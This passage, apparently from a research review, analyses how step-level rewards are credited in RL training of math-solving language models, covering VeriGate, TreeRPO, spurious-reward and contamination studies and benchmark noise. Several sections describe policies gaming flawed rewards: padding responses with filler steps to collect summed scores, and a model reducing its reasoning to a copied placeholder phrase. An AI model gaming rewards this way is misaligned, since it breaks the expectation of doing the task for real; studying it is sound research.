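| B | 2.3, 1.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.02, −0.60, −1.23, −1.37 |
| C | 5.1, 4.2, 3.3, 3.1, 2.8, 2.1, 1.4, 0.7 | 1.97, 1.35, 0.72, 0.58, 0.37, −0.12, −0.60, −1.09 |

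Responses B and C contain the same error at step 3. VeriGate penalises it in B but reinforces it in C, only because C has four filler steps after it. VeriGate also penalises B's second step, which is correct.

VeriGate gives the error in C an advantage of 0.72 because it sums the step scores while they are all positive, and the later subtraction can't undo the effect of length. *DeepSeekMath* normalises the scores before summing them, which gives the same error an advantage of −1.46. Mapping VeriGate's scores to a range from −1 to 1 before summing would lower the error's advantage to −0.11 without changing the PRM's judgements.

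Even with no errors or filler, the formula tends to make stopping less likely. If two four-step responses score 0.9 at every step, summing the scores from each step to the end gives 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The last step gets the lowest advantage because it has the fewest scores left to sum, and it normally contains the marker that ends the response. The common mean is only a baseline, so the objective is still to collect as many positive scores as possible.

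### Are the scores really never negative?

The example depends on the PRM's scale. Qwen's model card gives a range from 0 to 1, so adding a step can't lower the sum unless the training code rescales the scores first.

The model card's own sample shows that steps after a mistake can still score highly. The problem starts with 18 pink plastic flamingos. The neighbours repaint a third of them white, then add 18 more pink ones. The sample solution doesn't subtract the repainted birds from the pink total, so it gets a difference of 30 between pink and white instead of 24. The PRM scores its four steps 1.00, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.00. The faulty second step gets a low score, but the two later steps that carry the error forward get almost full marks. Summing the scores from the faulty step onward gives it a return of 2.17, compared with 0.7 for the filler in the running example.

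It is unclear whether VeriGate's policy grew wordier during training, because the published comparison of response lengths covers only high- and low-scoring wrong answers under the product reward. The limits on response length, 512 tokens for the smaller policy and 2,048 for the larger, would have restricted any growth. So would the smaller policy's short training run. If the stated rollout batch size counts prompts, it trained on only about 7,200 of them, roughly one pass through MATH. But the runs had no KL penalty, and VeriGate split steps at blank lines, so a policy could get more steps just by adding blank lines.

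Mixed groups do not reliably correct the padding. *Cliff* shows that GRPO with an outcome reward favours longer responses when the correct responses in a group are longer than the incorrect ones, and shorter responses when the correct ones are shorter. If padding does not affect whether an answer is right, GRPO would not systematically discourage padding that the policy learned in all-wrong groups. It would do so only when padding causes errors, for instance by using up the token limit before the answer.

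Even so, the sums worked better than single step scores in the ablation, by 2.5 points on average and on five of the six benchmarks. Single scores handle B and C more sensibly, since they give the error −1.52 in both responses and each filler step only 0.30. But the sums pass information about later mistakes back to the steps that led to them, which may help when padding is rare. Longer working might also help a small model that tends to skip steps. One run of each version isn't enough to separate these explanations, but it does show that a credit rule with an obvious flaw can still work in a short run when it applies only to problems where every answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues got much worse results when they summed uncentred scores on every problem.

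### TreeRPO: step signals from branching

*TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gets step-level credit without a PRM. The policy writes eight candidates for the first segment of a solution, then eight continuations of each, and then eight continuations of each of those, with at most 384 tokens per segment. A script checks the finished answers, and the reward of an earlier segment is the average reward of its continuations, which estimates how often the current policy succeeds from that point. The baseline compares each segment only with its siblings, the other continuations of the same text, so filler gets no credit unless it makes a right answer more likely.

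With $R$ for a segment's reward and $\mu$ for the average of its sibling group, the advantage is

$$\hat A=\frac{R-\mu}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Unlike GRPO's formula, this one gives small advantages when fractional rewards differ only slightly. Rewards of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 get advantages of ±0.04, while 0, 0, 1 and 1 get ±2. The formula also gives rare successes much more weight than GRPO does, because it divides by $\mu(1-\mu)$, which for outcomes of 0 and 1 is the variance rather than the standard deviation. A single success in a group of eight siblings gets an advantage of 8, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. Yang and colleagues discard sibling groups whose rewards differ by 0.1 or less.

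On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TreeRPO scored an average of 2.9 points higher than GRPO across four benchmarks, and its responses were 18.1% shorter. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of sampling. A full tree has 584 segments (8 + 64 + 512), while GRPO's eight responses of up to 1,152 tokens amount to 24 segments of the same length. TreeRPO may therefore generate up to 24 times as many tokens per problem, though branches that finish early reduce the difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tree sampling is slow. Agrawal and colleagues object that the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, which restricts the method to shallow trees.

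They also compare VeriGate directly with TreeRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reporting averages of 39.8% and 37.2% over three benchmarks. Most of the gap comes from AIME 2024, where VeriGate led by 6.5 points, or about two questions. TreeRPO was ahead by 0.7 points on MATH-500. They describe the training and evaluation setup as the same for both methods, but TreeRPO's three scores are identical to those in a table in *CATPO* (Singh, Dahiya and Goyal, 2026). That table averages eight samples per problem, while the VeriGate comparison is described as averaging 16. Two separate evaluations would be very unlikely to match to the decimal on all three scores. If the scores come from one earlier evaluation, the comparison was less controlled than it appears.

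### Recovering a right answer

TreeRPO has far more chances than GRPO to find a right answer, but if all of its branches fail, it has no signal either. In CATPO, Singh and colleagues try to repair such trees. They find the earliest point at which every branch fails, then have the policy critique the error there and write four new continuations with the critique in its context. The answer check scores these continuations, so a failed repair earns no reward. Together with a rule that gives more weight to informative trees, this raised the four-benchmark average from 35.6% to 37.5%, compared with 32.7% for GRPO. On the three benchmarks in the VeriGate comparison, CATPO averages 39.0%, which is less than a point below VeriGate, and it does not use a PRM.

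Other remedies differ mainly in whether they learn from the wrong answers or bring in a correct one. *EP-GRPO* (2026) derives advantages from the policy's uncertainty at each token, so it needs no successful response. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses right and wrong responses collected before training to find a direction associated with correctness, then ranks wrong responses by how well they align with it. Like VeriGate, this makes some wrong answers more likely based on an imperfect proxy. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) instead has the policy imitate correct solutions that a teacher model wrote in advance, with the same positive weight on every token. This cannot reward a wrong final answer, but it needs a teacher that can already solve the problem. VeriGate can train on problems that no available model solves, if the PRM can still recognise a useful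 step in a failed attempt.

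## How far the reported gains can be trusted

Most of the experiments behind these methods use mathematics problems, Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and short training runs. The main exceptions to Qwen are Gemma in the work of Setlur and colleagues, RhoMath and DeepSeekMath in VinePPO, and LLaMA and Mistral in *Math-Shepherd*. The reliance on Qwen is the most serious limit, because Qwen2.5-Math improves on standard benchmarks even when its reward is unrelated to the answer.

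### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward of 1 for | Points gained on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
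| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards at random produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The random and incorrect rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models in the study, and sometimes made them worse. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards do help a Llama model on two kinds of task, so the match between model and task may matter more than the model family.

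Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain from spurious rewards to the model writing code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 90% or more. Making the untrained model begin its solutions with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%.

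PPO's clipping, which GRPO inherits, can reinforce what a model already tends to do even when the rewards are random. With a clipping range of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 is unaffected by further penalties once its probability falls below 0.68, but rewards can still raise it. The upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an increase. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens more likely on average. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the steady gain disappeared, though single runs still drifted up or down by chance. Clipping never takes effect in PURE, so this mechanism can't explain its gains.

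### Benchmarks the model has already seen

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation: Qwen had seen the test problems before. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
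|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, it managed 2%.

Wu and colleagues tested rewards on problems no model could have memorised. They generated random arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those with five or ten operations. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it surpassed the best of 16 samples from the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain, and inverted rewards caused performance to collapse.

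Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains from spurious rewards. The arithmetic test doesn't fully support this, because it changes more than the model's familiarity with the problems. Its answers are long decimals, and the reward depends on how close the model gets, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might be useless on this test. The clipping bias also favours any likely token, whether it is part of a memorised answer or a useful way of working. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, lists the model's code habit, contamination and general model strength as competing explanations and describes the question as open.

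### What this means for comparing two rewards

Much of a trained model's improvement over the untrained model may have little to do with the reward. The untrained model's score is also uncertain. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.3% on MATH-500 with tuned settings, 14.9 points above the score in *Spurious Rewards*. Measured from 64.3%, the gain that *Spurious Rewards* reports from correct rewards would be about half as large. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that a trained model should at least beat a well-prompted base model.

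Comparing two rewards on the same model is safer, because both policies start with the same memorized material and tendencies. But the two rewards may bring these out at different rates. Suppose a PRM gives low scores to solutions written in code because it was trained on solutions written in words. This preference would raise accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B, which Shao and colleagues found to be right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. It would lower accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the PRM would look good on one model and bad on the other even if it detected no errors.

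The size of a lead can't rule this out. On MATH-500, correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points, and the credit rules in the earlier comparisons often differ by one to five points. A third run with shuffled step scores would be a useful control, since it would keep the scale of the rewards but remove their information. The random filter that Ye and colleagues compared with PROF came close to this control.

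Results on other model families and on unfamiliar problems therefore deserve more weight. These include the PAV results on Gemma and gains on Minerva Math. Qwen shows little sign of having memorised Minerva Math's text, although a low reproduction rate doesn't exclude looser forms of contamination.

### Noise in small benchmarks

If a policy answers $n$ problems once each and its true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score is

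$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When two policies answer the same $n$ problems, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy depends on $d$, the share of problems that exactly one of them gets right. If the policies are about equally accurate, this error is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. The table assumes an accuracy of 50% and $d=0.2$.

| Problems | Example | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference |
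|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME 2024 | 9.1 points | 8.2 points |
| 40 | AMC 2023 | 7.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 500 | MATH-500 | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 5,000 | full MATH test set | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

A lead has to exceed 16 points on AIME 2024, or 4 points on MATH-500, to meet the usual standard of two standard errors. Relative gains such as VeriGate's "about 20%" don't show how few questions separate two policies.

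Averaging many samples per problem removes the randomness from sampling answers, but not from the choice of the 30 test problems. It also doesn't account for differences between training runs, which can be large. PURE's repeated runs differed widely on AMC23, the benchmark behind most of PURE's lead.

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same evaluation on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even when scores were averaged over several seeds. They recommend at least ten evaluation runs on small benchmarks like these.

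PURE used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In another study, that model's scores on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten runs. If PURE's 8-point improvement on that benchmark comes from a single evaluation, it is less than two standard deviations.

Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models under one protocol. Most of the models trained with reinforcement learning from a distilled model were not clearly better than that distilled model. Reinforcement learning on Qwen base models did bring statistically significant gains, but the improvements on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025.

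The re-evaluation also included PRIME's final model, which averages 42.7% over the six benchmarks. The re-evaluation lists this model among supervised fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, but Cui and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Oat-Zero, which another group trained from the same base model without a PRM, averages 43.4%, and Qwen's own instruction-tuned version averages 42.1%. These similar scores suggest that the choice of reward matters less than the rest of the training setup. They don't contradict PRIME's lead over outcome-only training in its own experiments, because the models compared here had different training data.

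### Right answers and useful reasoning

Final-answer accuracy can't show whether the written reasoning is sound or whether the model used it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of the reasoning's role.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. CIR is the average distance between these probabilities and the final one:

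$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\left(p_k,\,p_T\right)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities, and it is zero when the probabilities are equal. A CIR near zero means the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to reason.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. After the stated answer is removed from the reasoning, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, uses what remains to generate an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

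Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and algorithmic problems. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the tasks that ended with low values of both, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from its instructions.

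The decline did not occur on the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The finding is therefore less worrying for hard mathematics than for tasks a model can learn to answer directly.

The researchers tested two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been close to zero, fine-tuning on 64 examples raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. The second remedy, adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward, improved both measures but left accuracy about the same, so comparing accuracy alone would have shown no benefit.

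Neither measure accounts for whether the steps are correct, so a mistake that determines the answer can produce a high CIR. If response C's four filler steps leave the answer unchanged and all steps are equally long, C has about half the CIR of B, because the filler adds only zeros to the average. That would discourage padding, but a policy could also raise its CIR by leaving the decisive calculation until the end.

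Human or model judgements of individual steps measure what a PRM is supposed to improve more directly than accuracy does. Experiments by Palandye and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues showed that these judgements don't always rise and fall with accuracy.

### Tests under the same conditions

A fair test of credit rules would apply them to the same step scores in the same training setup. *ExpRL* (2026) comes closest to this. It used a language model with access to a reference solution to score each partial solution, then turned the scores into advantages in three ways, which emphasised the gain at each step, the score relative to the end, or the score relative to the rest of the response. The share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts was broadly similar for all three. But all three centre the scores in some way, so the test leaves out raw sums, the rule that failed most clearly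 in the earlier experiments.

*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) compares its own method with two earlier ways of using an external PRM, so the comparison is useful but not independent. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes 108 training runs with four kinds of reward and 27 more with a real PRM, at three levels of compute. This design can separate the effects of reward type and compute budget, but it doesn't compare ways of crediting the same scores. No study appears to have compared sum-form credit, min-form credit, Delta and step advantages under one PRM with repeated training runs.

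The best-controlled result on compute is unfavourable to step rewards estimated from completions. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares methods at the same compute budget, using small Qwen models and several seeds per setting. With one completion per estimate, accuracy was 9.6 points below outcome-only GRPO (interval 8.7 to 10.4). The completions used 70% of the tokens, rising to as much as 91% with more completions per estimate. VinePPO's experiments favoured completions on training time, but they used a different algorithm and compared it with PPO. Neither result applies directly to a trained PRM, which scores a response without generating completions.

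Evidence from code and agent tasks is more scattered. *RLAnything* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, reports that its reward model alone gave a stronger learning signal than outcome rewards. That reward model, like PRIME's, is updated during training, so the result provides little evidence about frozen PRMs. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) takes step scores from a general-purpose model instead of training a PRM. It notes that trained PRMs do worse than prompted language models on data unlike their training data, which is a reason to doubt that a mathematics PRM would work for agents.

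*Every Step Counts* (2026), on writing database queries with tools, uses a credit rule that differs from those in the mathematics experiments. Each step's value mixes its own reward with the value of the next step:

$$V_t=(1-\beta)\,r_t+\beta\,V_{t+1}$$

The last process step keeps its own reward as its value. With $\beta=0.5$ and the scores of the running example, the erroneous third step gets 0.25 in B and 0.35 in C, while A's correct third step gets 0.9. The weights add up to 1, so filler can raise the erroneous step's value slightly, but its rewards can't accumulate as they do in a sum. The rule would be easy to test on mathematics.

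The evidence is thinnest for large models. Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter policy in 2022, but the main mathematics experiments since then stop at 9 billion. These experiments don't show how step rewards behave in policies with more than 30 billion parameters, or whether AI companies use step rewards in their current models. DeepSeek explained why it avoided step rewards, but only for R1.
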